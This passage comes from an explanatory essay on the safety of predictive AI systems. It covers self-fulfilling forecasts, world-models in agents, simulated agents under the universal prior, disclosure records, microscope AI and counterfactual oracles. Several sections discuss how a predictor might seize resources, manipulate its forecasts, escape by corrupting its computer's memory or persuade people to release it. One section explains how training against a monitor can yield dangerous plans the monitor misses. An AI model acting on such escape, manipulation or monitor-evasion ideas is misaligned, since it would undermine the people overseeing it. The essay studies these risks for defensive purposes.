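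The two parts might share weights, which would make it harder for training to remove one without damaging the other. Cohen and Hutter compare this case to a network that has learned to identify the subjects of pictures and the performers of audio recordings. If its training continues with pictures alone, it will gradually lose the ability to identify performers. They expect a shared network to lose its deceptive ability in the same way, but they say their argument depends on the network's design and is not conclusive. They also note that the examples of deception that Hubinger and colleagues gave in 2019 involved reinforcement learning, not imitation.

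### Agents need world-models

If every capable agent must contain a world-model, one might suspect that every good world-model is already an agent. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a version of the first claim. Their agents can carry out many different goals, each made up of as many as n sub-goals in sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of success on every such goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The theorem says that anyone who can watch how the agent responds to different goals can work out the probability p that a given action leads from one state to another. The error is at most

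√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The method gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observes which one it pursues. Suppose a machine makes a good part with unknown probability p each time it runs. The agent can succeed either by pressing a red button and then getting at most 6 good parts in 10 runs, or by pressing a blue button and then getting at least 7. A competent agent will press the button for the more likely outcome. Repeating the test with other cutoffs narrows down p from the agent's choices, even though the agent never states a probability.

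If p is 0.5 and the agent is optimal, the error in the estimate of p is at most 0.1 for 51-step goals and 0.05 for 201-step goals. For an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the error is still at most 0.1 if its goals have 501 steps. Long-term competence therefore requires an accurate model, even in an agent that often fails. Rare events are an exception. If p is 0.01, the estimate from an optimal agent on 101-step goals could be off by 0.014, which is more than p.

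Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the result of its next action may reveal nothing about these probabilities, because it can act perfectly without learning them. In an experiment with 20 states and five possible actions, they recovered more accurate models from agents that could handle longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. The theorem covers only settings where the agent can see the full state of its surroundings and the probabilities never change.

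The converse does not follow. Richens and colleagues state that they prove a world-model is present in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan. Planning requires a goal as well as a model. In the earlier example of a cup on a table, a planner whose goal is to get the cup onto the floor will push it, and one whose goal is to keep it on the table will not, even if both use the same forecasts.

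The paper offers some indirect support for Hubinger's worry. Richens and colleagues note that an accurate world-model can be used to find good behaviour for any well-defined objective without more data. A very capable predictor might therefore need only a goal and a search procedure to become a very capable agent. The theorem does not address whether predictive training would add that goal and search procedure.

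### Choosing what to think about

A predictor with limited computing time has to decide which facts to consider and which calculations to run. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that even a system that only answers questions "needs goals in order to decide how to think". It has to gather information, choose among a vast number of possible answers and, if it is to become superintelligent, improve its own code. He thinks people overlook this because answering a question feels effortless. For example, somebody who looks at a watch and says "7:30" does not feel they are pursuing a goal, even though they bought the watch on purpose and learned as a baby to turn their head.

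Cohen and Hutter describe how this might lead to disaster. One part of the predictor directs the predictor's attention, with the goal of making accurate predictions. Most goals are easier to achieve with control over humanity and all its resources. The attention-directing part would realise this and try to take control.

They reply that getting one prediction right is a very short-term goal, so the claim about "most goals" is weak here. Their main objection concerns what the attention-directing part would believe about its own choices. They compare two possible models:

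- Model N covers only the effects of each choice on the current computation, and stops when the prediction is complete.
- Model M also says that the computation takes place on a computer on Earth, and that each choice may affect the world through that computer.

Both models fit past experience equally well, because no choice has ever had a visible effect on the outside world before the prediction was finished. Model N is much simpler, so the attention-directing part will probably learn it. If so, that part will have no incentive to search for ways to affect the world.

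To predict human behaviour, the system needs a detailed understanding of Earth, including the computer. Cohen and Hutter argue that this understanding is not enough for Model M, because it covers only what the computer actually does. To compare several choices, the attention-directing part also needs predictions of what would happen after choices it does not make. Model M therefore needs additional rules that link each possible choice to a physical state of the machine.

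This reply assumes that the part's goal covers only the current forecast. If a system keeps learning after deployment, a forecast's effects return as data too late to improve that forecast, so they don't help a part with that goal. A part whose goal was accuracy over many forecasts would have a use for Model M, and engineers who choose models by their performance in use might favour models that contain such a part.

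### Judging a guess by its consequences

A predictor might also choose an answer for its effects because of a mistake in reasoning. In *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* (2019), Byrnes imagines asking a system to complete the sentence "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is [blank]." Engineers then train it on journal articles about whatever material it names, and the system has learned to expect this. It is choosing between pyrite, whose articles tend to be confusing, and hematite, whose articles make sense. If the system picks the answer that leads to the more plausible text overall, it may answer hematite because of the articles that would follow.

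Suppose the system assigns a probability of 60% to pyrite and 40% to hematite. It divides the 60% evenly among ten possible articles about pyrite and the 40% evenly between two about hematite, so each complete text about pyrite has a probability of 6% and each one about hematite has 20%. A program that searches for the single most likely text will answer hematite, but a program that adds up all the possible continuations will still give pyrite 60%. A commenter named interstice made essentially this point, and recommended sampling answers according to their probabilities instead of searching for the most likely text.

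Byrnes accepted that this reasoning would be illogical but thought a system relying on rules of thumb might still use it. He later described the error more generally. Suppose a system gives X a probability of 60% and Y 10%, then learns that X always causes Y. It should usually raise the probability of Y to at least 60%. If it lowers the probability of X to 10% instead, it is rejecting X because of what X would cause. Byrnes compared this to dismissing a forecast of very rapid AI progress because the consequences would be bizarre. He added that this is not always a mistake, since an implausible consequence can be a good reason to doubt a claim.

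In a stranger example, the system is completing a news story about a European law and evaluates a continuation that contains a plea for help. The plea says that the system is trapped in a computer chip and needs an input of zeros. This is an unlikely way to continue the story, but the system predicts that somebody might see the plea and supply a long string of zeros. The zeros would be so easy to predict that the system might rate the complete text as plausible.

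Interstice doubted that gradient descent would produce this behaviour. If the real story continues with "corn", training makes "corn" more likely and the plea less likely, whatever might have come afterwards. Byrnes replied that the behaviour could be a side effect of habits that training does reward. A predictor benefits from looking for patterns everywhere, perhaps including in its own processing. It also benefits from considering what a whole passage is about before guessing the next word, and together these habits could lead it to choose words for their effects. Interstice answered that training would weaken any habit that led to bad guesses about the next word. Another commenter saw several reasons why a sophisticated predictor might look ahead, but was not convinced that training would encourage it to act strategically.

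Byrnes worried about this error in 2019 because he wanted an ironclad guarantee that a predictor would never manipulate anyone. By 2021, he regarded it as one more reasoning error in a "long boring list". He expected it to appear mostly early in training and to fade as the system learned to monitor its own thinking.

The 2019 post ends its examples with a "homework problem" for readers, which is to test whether, and under what conditions, this happens in language models. One could train several copies of a model on the solar-cell task and vary only how confusing the later articles are. If the copies named pyrite less often when the pyrite articles were more confusing, this would be evidence of the error.

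Such a test should use base models, which have had only predictive training. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all the leading language models as reinforcement learning agents that training keeps close to a purely predictive "base policy". If a finished chatbot appears to pursue a goal, the goal may therefore have come from the reinforcement learning.

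### Simulated agents

A predictor without goals of its own may still have to simulate people who have them. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes imagines a predictor whose world-model includes him. Suppose he would look for signs that he lives in a simulation and try to break out if he found any. The predictor might simulate him doing this, and the simulated Byrnes might corrupt the computer's memory and take control of the predictor. Byrnes considers the logic "pretty sound".

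A simulated plan does not usually affect the real world. Cohen and Hutter describe a predictor that simulates somebody planning to manufacture computers. The plan might involve sending emails and drawing on a bank account, but no computers will be made unless something actually sends the emails. Similarly, a simulated hacker typing at a simulated keyboard can break into only a simulated machine. To escape, the hacker would need a plan whose steps were changes to the real computer's memory. A predictor imitating ordinary human reasoning does not need to make such plans.

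The predictor's plans can affect the world if people connect its output to real tools. Cohen and Hutter consider a language model that continues a story in which a superintelligence takes over the world. They argue that the story could not contain a workable plan, because human authors do not know how to do this. This is a reasonable answer to fears of extinction, but it does not rule out lesser harms. Some people know how to break into computers, and a model that imitated them at a real terminal might succeed.

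The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has made a more abstract argument about simulated agents. It concerns the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, an idealised way of making predictions. The method gives every possible computer program a weight that halves with each extra bit of length. It discards programs whose output does not match the data so far, then predicts by a weighted vote among the rest.

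Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings may evolve in them. Christiano argues that these beings might realise that somebody elsewhere is using the universal prior to make important decisions. They could produce output that matches that person's data perfectly until a crucial moment, then change it to serve their own interests. Mark Xu, in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, concludes that many of the programs will contain agents who try to influence the predictions, and that these agents will succeed.

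Cohen and Hutter doubt that such programs would have much weight. In their reading of Christiano, the beings choose at random from worlds that are important and easy to exploit, then broadcast data from the one they chose. But a program could choose from the same list of worlds without simulating any beings. If that saves 20 bits, the simpler program has about a million times as much weight. Christiano had suggested that the beings might gain an advantage because any program must specify where in the universe the data come from, which takes many bits. Cohen and Hutter answer that the beings gain no advantage because they have to specify this too. Intelligent beings might, however, find a better strategy than choosing at random.

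*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises another objection. No program can compute the universal prior exactly, so beings inside a program cannot work out exactly what somebody using the prior would predict, although they might be able to approximate it. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* partly retracts a different objection, which is that if the universal prior correctly gives these beings significant weight, then perhaps we should take them seriously too, and their influence is not really an attack.

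The argument applies to real predictors only if they resemble the universal prior closely enough. A neural network does not consider every possible program, and gradient descent may not find one that contains scheming beings. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano considers his argument only possibly correct for the advanced AI that people will actually build.

Byrnes is mildly optimistic about simulated agents. He treats them as part of the wider problem of protecting an AGI from anyone who might manipulate it. In the design he expects, the world-model does a limited amount of computation each time the planner consults it. A mature system could learn not to simulate an unfamiliar and possibly hostile algorithm step by step, or to do so only in a secure environment. One commenter replied that a dangerous agent might form early in training, before the system was competent enough to protect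 itself. Byrnes agreed that safe motivations would have to develop before dangerous abilities. He said he disliked such races and wished he had better ideas for avoiding them.

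## Disclosure to the model

Byrnes proposes a rule that nobody should read the world-model and act on what they find without disclosing this to the model. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* lists three ways to follow the rule. Engineers can leave the model alone while it learns, then switch off learning permanently and study the result. They can read its forecasts but keep anything they do in response out of its data. Or they can read the forecasts, act on them and disclose both facts in the model's inputs. In the stock example, the model could then learn that the price rose because people acted on its forecast.

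### What a planner already discloses

Byrnes thinks an ordinary planner more or less follows the rule already. If a robot arm's planner reads a forecast and pushes a cup, the push becomes part of the history that the world-model learns from.

The history may not show why the planner chose to push, but this usually matters little because the planner relied on forecasts that the world-model had computed from the same history, and perhaps on some random sampling. It had no other information that the cup was about to fall anyway.

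When a person outside the system acts on a forecast, the robot's history does not record the action as it would record the robot's own. For example, a factory robot's world-model might forecast that a conveyor belt will jam. A technician sees the forecast on a screen and slows the belt, and the belt does not jam. Because the robot's history does not include the slowing, training makes the model less likely to forecast a jam next time. The technician may also have heard a grinding noise that the robot has no microphone to detect. Even if somebody tells the model that the belt slowed down, its data will not include the noise.

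Byrnes does want engineers to read the world-model for safety monitoring, but without letting their responses reach its data.

### The contents of a record

Byrnes does not say what a record should contain. The toy market, in which observers buy a stock when its forecast is high enough, suggests at least four items.

| Item | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Which output somebody read | Version 14's forecast of 0.62 for today's price | The model cannot learn how people respond to high and low forecasts |
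| When they read it and acted | Read at 9:05, bought at 9:20 | The model may treat a purchase made after a price rise as its cause |
| Who read it | Trading desk A | The model lumps together readers who respond differently |
| What they did | Bought 10,000 shares, or did nothing | The model attributes the effect of the purchase to something else |

The record also needs an entry for days when people read the forecast and did nothing. Otherwise the model cannot distinguish them from days when somebody forgot to fill in the record. Each entry should include the forecast itself, because a retrained model would probably produce a different number for the same day. It should leave out anything that happened after the price was settled, because an entry such as "sold at a profit at 16:00" would reveal the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

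Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, make a statistical case for keeping such logs. They prove that if a model learns without seeing the forecasts that influenced its data, it will make avoidable errors once somebody replaces the forecasting program. When outcomes respond linearly to forecasts, the extra squared error is

(strength of the feedback)² × (average squared difference between old and new forecasts).

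On the video site described earlier, each extra minute in the forecast added half a minute of watching. If a new program's forecasts differ from the old ones by 4 minutes, the extra squared error is 0.5² × 4² = 4, so the model is typically off by 2 minutes. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that benchmark datasets seldom record the forecasts that were in use.

### The toy market with a record

In the toy market, the chance of a rise is r, or r + 0.4 if the observers buy, which they do when the forecast is 0.5 or more. With r = 0.5 and no record, the forecast drifted to 0.9.

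Now add an input b to the model's data, equal to 1 on days when the observers bought and 0 on other days. Training can fit a separate figure for each:

p(rise | b = 0) = r = 0.5
p(rise | b = 1) = r + 0.4 = 0.9.

After 100 days of each kind, the typical error would be about 0.05 in the first figure and 0.03 in the second. If the observers stopped trading, the model with a record would already have the right forecast. The model without a record would keep forecasting 0.9 until somebody retrained it.

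The data have to include days when the observers buy and days when they don't. If the engineers start recording only after the forecast has reached 0.9, the observers will be buying every day and the model will have no examples from which to learn r. The engineers would then have to persuade the observers to stay out of the market on some days.

Boeken and colleagues state a condition under which a forecast for a given action has exactly one correct value. With Y for the outcome, A for the action and F for the forecast, it is

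P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A),

where do(F) means that somebody sets the forecast from outside. In words, once we know the action, changing the forecast makes no further difference. The toy market meets this condition because forecasts move the price only through the purchases in the record. It would fail if a newspaper also printed the forecast and its readers bought stock without telling the model. Boeken and colleagues prove that if a causal diagram leaves a route like this open, and we assume nothing else, then some system that fits the diagram has no correct forecast.

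### Observing an action and causing one

A model can still learn the wrong lesson from a record of actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this happens when a model trained to predict an expert starts making the expert's choices itself.

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other contains a frog. The expert knows which is which and always opens the box with the prize. A model trained on recordings of the expert therefore learns, correctly, that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it does not know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. If it treats its own choice like one of the expert's, it will be certain of a prize, although the real chance is 50%.

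The mistake is to treat an intervention as an observation. Let θ be the location of the prize and a the box that the model opens. The two calculations are

P(prize | a) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) × P(θ | a) = 1
P(prize | do(a)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) × P(θ) = ½,

where the sums run over both locations. An expert's choice is evidence about θ, so the first line uses P(θ | a). The model's own choice is not, so the second line leaves the probabilities of the two locations as they were.

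With repeated choices, the error can reinforce itself. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms, where the best arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chose the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model starts with a 20% probability that arm 3 is the best, tries it, and wins nothing. A correct calculation lowers the probability to about 8%. But if the model counts its own choice as expert advice, the probability rises to 33% despite the loss.

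The team ran each method three times for 20 rounds. When the model treated its own choices as evidence, it settled on the best arm in one run and on poor arms in the other two. When it treated them as interventions, it explored more, and in every run it chose the best arm at least eight times in the last ten rounds.

Language models face the same problem, because they generate text and then read it back as part of the conversation. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's text ends up in its own training data, retraining will only confirm its biases. Labelling the words the model produced would help, but only if training also teaches the model to use the labels correctly. In their method, an expert watches the model and reveals the action it should have taken at each step. They considered it an open problem to learn this from recordings alone, without an expert.

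The error is small when the model's other observations already reveal what the expert knows, and it disappears if there is no hidden information. A planner's own actions are therefore fairly safe to learn from. Ortega and colleagues point to a parallel in the brain, which sends a copy of each movement command to the sensory system so that it does not mistake the body's movements for outside events.

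### When buyers know something the model does not

The buyers in the toy market can serve as the expert. Suppose they hear a good rumour about the stock on half the days, and the model has no access to rumours.

| Type of day | Chance of a rise if nobody buys | Chance of a rise if they buy | How often they buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good rumour | 50% | 90% | 80% of days |
| No rumour | 30% | 70% | 20% of days |

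Buying always adds 40 percentage points to the chance of a rise, but most purchases happen on days when the stock would have been more likely to rise anyway. The record will show rises on 86% of the days with purchases and 34% of the others, so the model will estimate the effect at 52 points. A perfect log of purchases does not correct this, because it does not include the rumour.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues estimate the effect of the forecast instead of the effect of the purchase. They want to know

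E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

the average outcome for a case with features x if somebody sets the forecast to ŷ. The forecasting program cannot hear rumours either, so among cases with the same features, a rumour has no influence on the forecast.

The difficulty is that most programs always give the same forecast for the same features. On the video site, average watch time is s + 0.5 × forecast, where s depends on quality, and the forecasts settle at 2s. From then on, three formulas fit the data equally well: s + 0.5 × forecast, 2s, and the forecast alone. Suppose a new program forecasts 12 minutes for a video with s = 10. The formulas predict 16, 20 and 12 minutes respectively, and the true average is 16.

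Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that such data cannot in general reveal a forecast's effect, but they identify three situations that make it possible.

- **Random variation.** The old program sometimes gives different forecasts for identical cases, and each forecast that the new program might issue had some chance of appearing before.
- **Forecasts that are more complicated than the world.** Suppose the outcome is 2x + 0.5 × forecast, and the forecast is x² + x. The outcome then works out to 2.5x + 0.5x². If we know that x has only a straight-line effect of its own, the curve must come from the forecast, so we can recover the 0.5 and then the 2. This works only if the two effects simply add together.
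- **Forecasts that come in categories.** If a bank's program labels applicants "safe" or "risky", people just above and below the cutoff are nearly identical but get different labels. A jump in outcomes at the cutoff must come from the label. To draw conclusions about people far from the cutoff, we again have to assume that the effects add together.

The team tested all three conditions with real census data on income and simulated effects of forecasts. Under each condition, a model that took the old forecasts as an input was about as accurate under the new program as one trained on data from that program. A small amount of random noise was enough to achieve this. When none of the three held, including the forecasts made the model less accurate. The errors grew as the new forecasts moved further from the old ones, so the team recommends changing a program gradually.

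### Reading at random

In the market with rumours, the engineers can toss a coin each morning and show the buyers the forecast only if it lands heads. Suppose the forecast is always high enough to interest the buyers, and they never buy without seeing it. On heads days they buy half the time, following the pattern in the table, and the stock rises on 60% of days. On tails days they never buy, and it rises on 40%. Showing the forecast therefore raises the chance of a rise by 20 percentage points. Because it leads to purchases on only half the days, the effect per purchase is 20 / 0.5, or 40 points. The rumours no longer distort the estimate because the coin is unrelated to them.

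The record needs to include the result of each coin toss, and the model has to compare heads days with tails days. Comparing days with and without purchases would bring back the original error. The method also assumes that showing the forecast affects the price only through recorded purchases.

Randomisation can be slow and hard to justify. Even with 800 days of each kind, the estimate would typically be off by about 5 points, and 1,600 trading days is more than six years for one stock. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that randomising credit forecasts would amount to giving borrowers random interest rates, which regulations prohibit. Withholding a forecast from a random group is easier to justify when nobody knows whether the forecast helps, as with the medical risk scores discussed earlier.

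One person's forecast can also affect somebody else. If the buyers have a fixed amount of money, a high forecast for one stock may lead them to sell another. The effect measured in a test on a single stock would then differ from the effect of using the program for the whole market. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues leave this problem for later research.

### Early mistakes and faulty records

Byrnes says that disclosure is "not a rock-solid solution", because the model may draw false conclusions before it has enough data. If r = 0.4 and it has data from only five days with purchases and five without, there is a 14% chance that the stock rose no more often on the days with purchases, which would suggest that buying has no effect or lowers the price. After 50 days of each kind, the chance is less than one in 10,000. Byrnes is not especially worried, since every part of an AGI's world-model starts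 out wrong and he expects other early confusions to cause more trouble.

Late records cause a different problem. If the model learns from Monday's price on Monday evening but the record of Monday's purchases arrives on Thursday, it will already have attributed any rise in that price to something else. Adding the purchases to Thursday's data would not fix this, and could make the model connect them with Thursday's price. The engineers should either wait until a day's record is complete before training on that day, or train on Monday's data again with the purchases included. Waiting is simpler but leaves the model a few days out of date.

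Incomplete records can bring back the original drift. Suppose r = 0.4 and the observers have been buying on a random half of days, but a clerk forgets to record 40% of the purchases. Out of 100 days, 30 have a recorded purchase, and the stock rises on 24 of them. The other 70 include 50 days without a purchase and 20 with an unrecorded one. The stock rises on 20 of the 50 and 16 of the 20, for a total of 36. The model will therefore estimate the chance of a rise without buying as 36 / 70, or 51%, instead of 40%.

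If the observers buy whenever this figure is at least 50%, they will now buy every day. Every day without an entry will then be a day when they forgot to record a purchase, and the model's estimate for a day without buying will rise to 80%. The record still contains most of the purchases, but the model is as wrong about the undisturbed stock as it would be without a record.

A separate code for "unknown" would help if the clerk knows which entries are missing, but not with a reader whose existence the engineers do not suspect, such as an employee who sells the forecasts to a friend.

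### More than one correct forecast

Even with complete records and plenty of data, disclosure does not determine which forecast the model should publish. With r = 0.4, forecasts of 0.4 and 0.8 both remain self-consistent, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. Choosing between them requires another rule, which will also determine whether people buy. The model could instead publish both figures with the conditions under which each holds, and leave the decision to the observers.

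### No correct forecast

Suppose a different group of readers treats a high forecast as a signal to sell. The stock rises with probability 0.6 if the forecast is below 0.5, and with probability 0.2 otherwise. A forecast of 0.6 makes the true probability 0.2, and a forecast of 0.2 makes it 0.6. No forecast is self-consistent, and complete retraining would alternate between these two numbers forever.

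In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this kind of problem made economic forecasting impossible, because any authoritative public forecast would change the economy. Grunberg and Modigliani answered him with a study of prices in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon made a similar argument about election forecasts that year. Both papers showed that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and varies continuously with the forecast.

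*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains Simon's argument with a drawing of a square, with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both from 0 to 1. The forecast equals the outcome on the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right. A line showing the outcome for each forecast runs from the left edge to the right edge, and it must touch the diagonal somewhere unless it has a break. In the market with sellers, the line breaks at a forecast of 0.5, where the outcome drops from 0.6 to 0.2 and skips over the diagonal.

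A gradual response would restore a correct forecast. If some readers sell at a forecast of 0.4, others at 0.6 and the rest in between, the probability of a rise might fall in a straight line from 0.6 to 0.2 over that range:

F(f) = 1.4 − 2f.

Solving F(f) = f gives a forecast of about 0.467. A real crowd contains a whole number of people, so its response has small jumps, but these hardly matter in a large crowd.

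Retraining may not find this forecast. If the model starts at 0.5, the stock rises 40% of the time, so retraining moves the forecast to 0.4. The next forecasts are 0.6 and 0.2, and they alternate between these two values from then on. Someone who knew F could calculate 0.467 directly, but *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that this means knowing how far people believe the forecast. If only half as many readers responded, the correct forecast would be 0.5. Disclosure helps because a model could estimate F from a log of forecasts and responses.

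In more complicated settings, continuity is not always enough for a correct public forecast to exist. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a whole economy under uncertainty and found that, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

When the response does jump, randomising the forecasts partly solves the problem. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a program that may randomise can always learn forecasts that match outcomes on average, even if the response is discontinuous. In the market with sellers, a program could forecast 0.49 on about 73% of days and 0.50 on the rest. Its average forecast would be 0.493, and the stock would rise on 49.3% of days.

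This agreement is of little use to a reader. The stock rises 60% of the time after a forecast of 0.49 and 20% of the time after a forecast of 0.50, so the forecasts are right only if the reader treats 0.49 and 0.50 as practically the same. Perdomo warns that well-matched forecasts can be poor, and he constructs a case in which they pass a very broad set of tests but explain none of the variation in outcomes.

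### Does disclosure only protect accuracy?

One commenter on Byrnes's post thought the rule protects only the model's accuracy. Another called it a really good point for systems like the Predict-O-Matic.

In the toy market with r = 0.5, disclosure keeps the model's predictions accurate when the observers' behavior changes, such as when nobody buys. It doesn't improve the everyday forecasts, because the model without a record correctly forecasts a 90% chance of a rise as long as the observers keep buying. But a planner has to predict the effects of changes whenever it compares actions. If it used the model without a record to evaluate a plan in which the observers stop buying, it would predict a 90% chance of a rise when the true chance is 50%. A similar error in a hospital or a factory could hurt people.

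But the commenter is right that a correct model does not restrain a planner with bad goals. With a record, the model learns that publishing a high forecast can increase the chance of a price rise by 40 points. A planner whose goal was to raise the price could use that to choose which forecast to publish.

### Does disclosure teach the model that its outputs have effects?

Byrnes's own argument suggests this second objection, although his commenters did not raise it. He relies partly on the premise that training gives a predictor no reason to represent its effects on the world. A disclosure record gives the model such a reason, because to predict the price well it now has to represent the fact that a forecast of 0.62 led somebody to buy.

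The danger seems limited for two reasons. First, the record describes finished forecasts and does not cover the effects of individual steps in the calculation, so it does not teach the model how to tamper with its computer. Second, a model can represent its influence without using it, since gradient descent on settled prices does not reward a forecast for having moved a later one.

Hiding the effects of its outputs from the model may not work for long either. A capable predictor that processes news could encounter an article about traders who follow its forecasts. It would then have evidence that its outputs have effects, but it would still lack the data to estimate them correctly.

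The objection is stronger if engineers choose among models by their scores in use, or train them by reinforcement learning on those scores, since both methods can reward influence. A model that has already learned how readers respond has less to learn before it can exploit them. In the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, selection acted on strategies that some learners had already found by chance, and disclosure could make such strategies easier to find. Engineers who keep a disclosure record therefore have more reason than others to test their models on outcomes that are already settled, rather than pick the model that scored best on outcomes it had influenced.

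## Designs that cut the path from forecast to action

With disclosure, people act on a forecast and tell the model that they did. The four designs below instead try to stop the forecast from affecting the model's data or score. The strictest lets nobody read the model until it has finished learning. The most permissive lets people ask what each of their options would lead to and choose the one they like best.

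### Studying a model that has stopped learning

The strictest option in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* is to study a model only after its learning has permanently stopped, an approach researchers call microscope AI. They examine the network's weights and internal activity to find out what it has learned about the world, without putting it in charge of anything. A chemist might search a model trained on journal articles for a link between two properties of a material, then test the link in a laboratory.

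Nothing people do with such a discovery can change the model, because its weights are frozen. In the toy market, where observers buy a stock if its forecast is at least 0.5, a model trained this way with r = 0.4 would contain the figure 0.4 and could not drift to 0.8. But it would contain nothing about the effect of the observers' purchases, because the observers bought nothing during training.

A frozen model also goes out of date. If the company does worse and r falls to 0.2, the model still contains 0.4, so engineers will eventually want to train a replacement. The new training data will reflect what people did because of the first model. If they traded on what they found, the replacement will learn from prices that those trades moved, and the feedback loop will return, running once per generation of models. To prevent this, the engineers would need a record of how people used the old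 model.

The other difficulty is interpreting the model's contents. A large network consists of billions of unlabelled numbers, and a researcher who misreads them may act on something the model never learned.

Byrnes says supporters of microscope AI disagree with his view that prediction alone will not lead to AGI. One commenter thought this misdescribed them, saying they hope that knowledge taken from a model will let people solve their problems without relying on an agent. If so, the design's value depends on how much people can achieve with better knowledge but without a machine acting on it for them.

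### Reading a model that is still learning

For safety monitoring, Byrnes recommends a looser rule that lets people read the model while it learns, as long as their responses stay out of the data it learns from. For example, an engineer might look at the forecasts a warehouse robot's planner is using and notice that the planner is comparing ways to block a door. Because the model stays up to date, the engineer sees its current predictions.

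Monitoring is useful only if someone responds to what it reveals. Shutting the robot down permanently satisfies the rule because there will be no later data, but milder responses usually break it. For example, if the engineer props the door open, the robot's cameras will record this, and the model will have to attribute the open door to something other than its own forecast.

The engineers could delete the data from every time somebody acted, but the remaining data can be unrepresentative. In the earlier market with rumours, the stock would rise on 40% of days if nobody ever bought, but it rises on only 34% of the days when the buyers choose to stay out. If the engineers delete every day with a purchase, the model will underestimate how often the stock would rise without purchases by six percentage points.

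Monitoring can also affect which models engineers keep. Suppose 10 of 100 trained models contain a dangerous plan and the monitor detects nine of them. Discarding those nine leaves one dangerous model among 91. But if the engineers repeatedly adjust the training until the monitor raises no alarms, they may end up with models whose dangerous plans the monitor cannot detect. What people read has then shaped the final model, even though no decision has entered the training data.

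### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed a question-answering system, or oracle. Its training scores only answers that nobody has read, so people can read and act on the other answers freely.

1. People ask about a quantity F that a machine can measure later, such as a company's profit next quarter.
2. The oracle produces an answer o, and a random draw determines whether to erase it.
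3. On the rare occasions when the draw calls for erasure, nobody sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the true value of F, and rewards the oracle with a proper scoring rule S.
4. On all other occasions, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

The reward is therefore

R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if the answer was erased and 0 if it was not. The answer with the highest expected reward is

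o = E(F | erasure),

the average value of F when nobody reads o. On those occasions o cannot change F, so the scoring rule favours honesty again.

As a worst case, Armstrong and O'Rourke suppose that some possible answer would persuade people to release the oracle, and that the oracle would get the highest possible reward if it escaped. Even then, the oracle gains nothing by giving that answer. The answer can only persuade people who read it, and by the time they do, the oracle has already shut down with a reward of zero.

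*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows the same thing with a diagram of two parallel worlds. People read the oracle's answer only in the actual world, and the reward depends only on the other world. No path leads from the actual world to the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world.

### What the oracle learns and what it misses

Armstrong and O'Rourke say only that the probability of erasure should be small. At a rate of 1%, 10,000 forecasts give about 100 scored cases. An oracle estimating a probability of 0.4 from 100 cases would typically be off by about 5 percentage points, compared with half a point if all 10,000 were scored. Asking many questions at once recovers some of the loss, since a single erasure can cover them all. With 50 questions each time, the same 100 erasures would yield 5,000 scored answers, although answers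 about the same day are not independent.

In the toy market with r = 0.4, an erased forecast can't lead anyone to buy, so the oracle learns to forecast 0.4. That forecast is accurate if nobody reads it, and it stays accurate when the observers read it only because 0.4 is too low to make them buy. If they bought at 0.4 or above, publishing the forecast would lead them to buy, and the stock would rise 80% of the time. With r = 0.5, the oracle would forecast 0.5, the usual observers would buy, and the stock would rise 90% of the time.

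Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies. A small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, had to predict each company's profit. Profits ranged from 0 to 25 when no one saw the predictions. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if people saw a prediction of 6.

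The network learned only from erased predictions, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones. By the paper's formula, a perfectly trained network should have a mean squared error of about 19 on published predictions, or a typical error of 4.4. A self-consistent prediction for the company in the example would be 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The oracle's answer of 6 is less accurate as a prediction of what will happen, but it describes the company without the effect of publishing the prediction.

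A counterfactual oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody read its answer, which is what people want for some questions. Holtman points out that somebody who asks about future risks hopes the warnings will not come true. If the oracle describes a disaster, people can then prevent it.

The oracle can answer only questions that an automatic system can score. If people ask whether a medical treatment will work, they must carry out the treatment when the answer is erased, or there will be no outcome to score. They also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. If they did this in the market with r = 0.5, they would read the second oracle's answer 99% of the time and buy, so the stock would rise on about 90% of the occasions that count toward the first oracle's score. The first oracle would then learn to answer 0.9 instead of 0.5.

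### Leaks from erased answers

The design fails if an erased answer affects the outcome through a side channel, such as a technician glancing at the stored answers or the scoring system sending them to a program that trades stocks. Byrnes gives this risk as a reason postdiction may be even safer. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle can affect the world only through its answers and that nobody can manipulate the automatic scoring.

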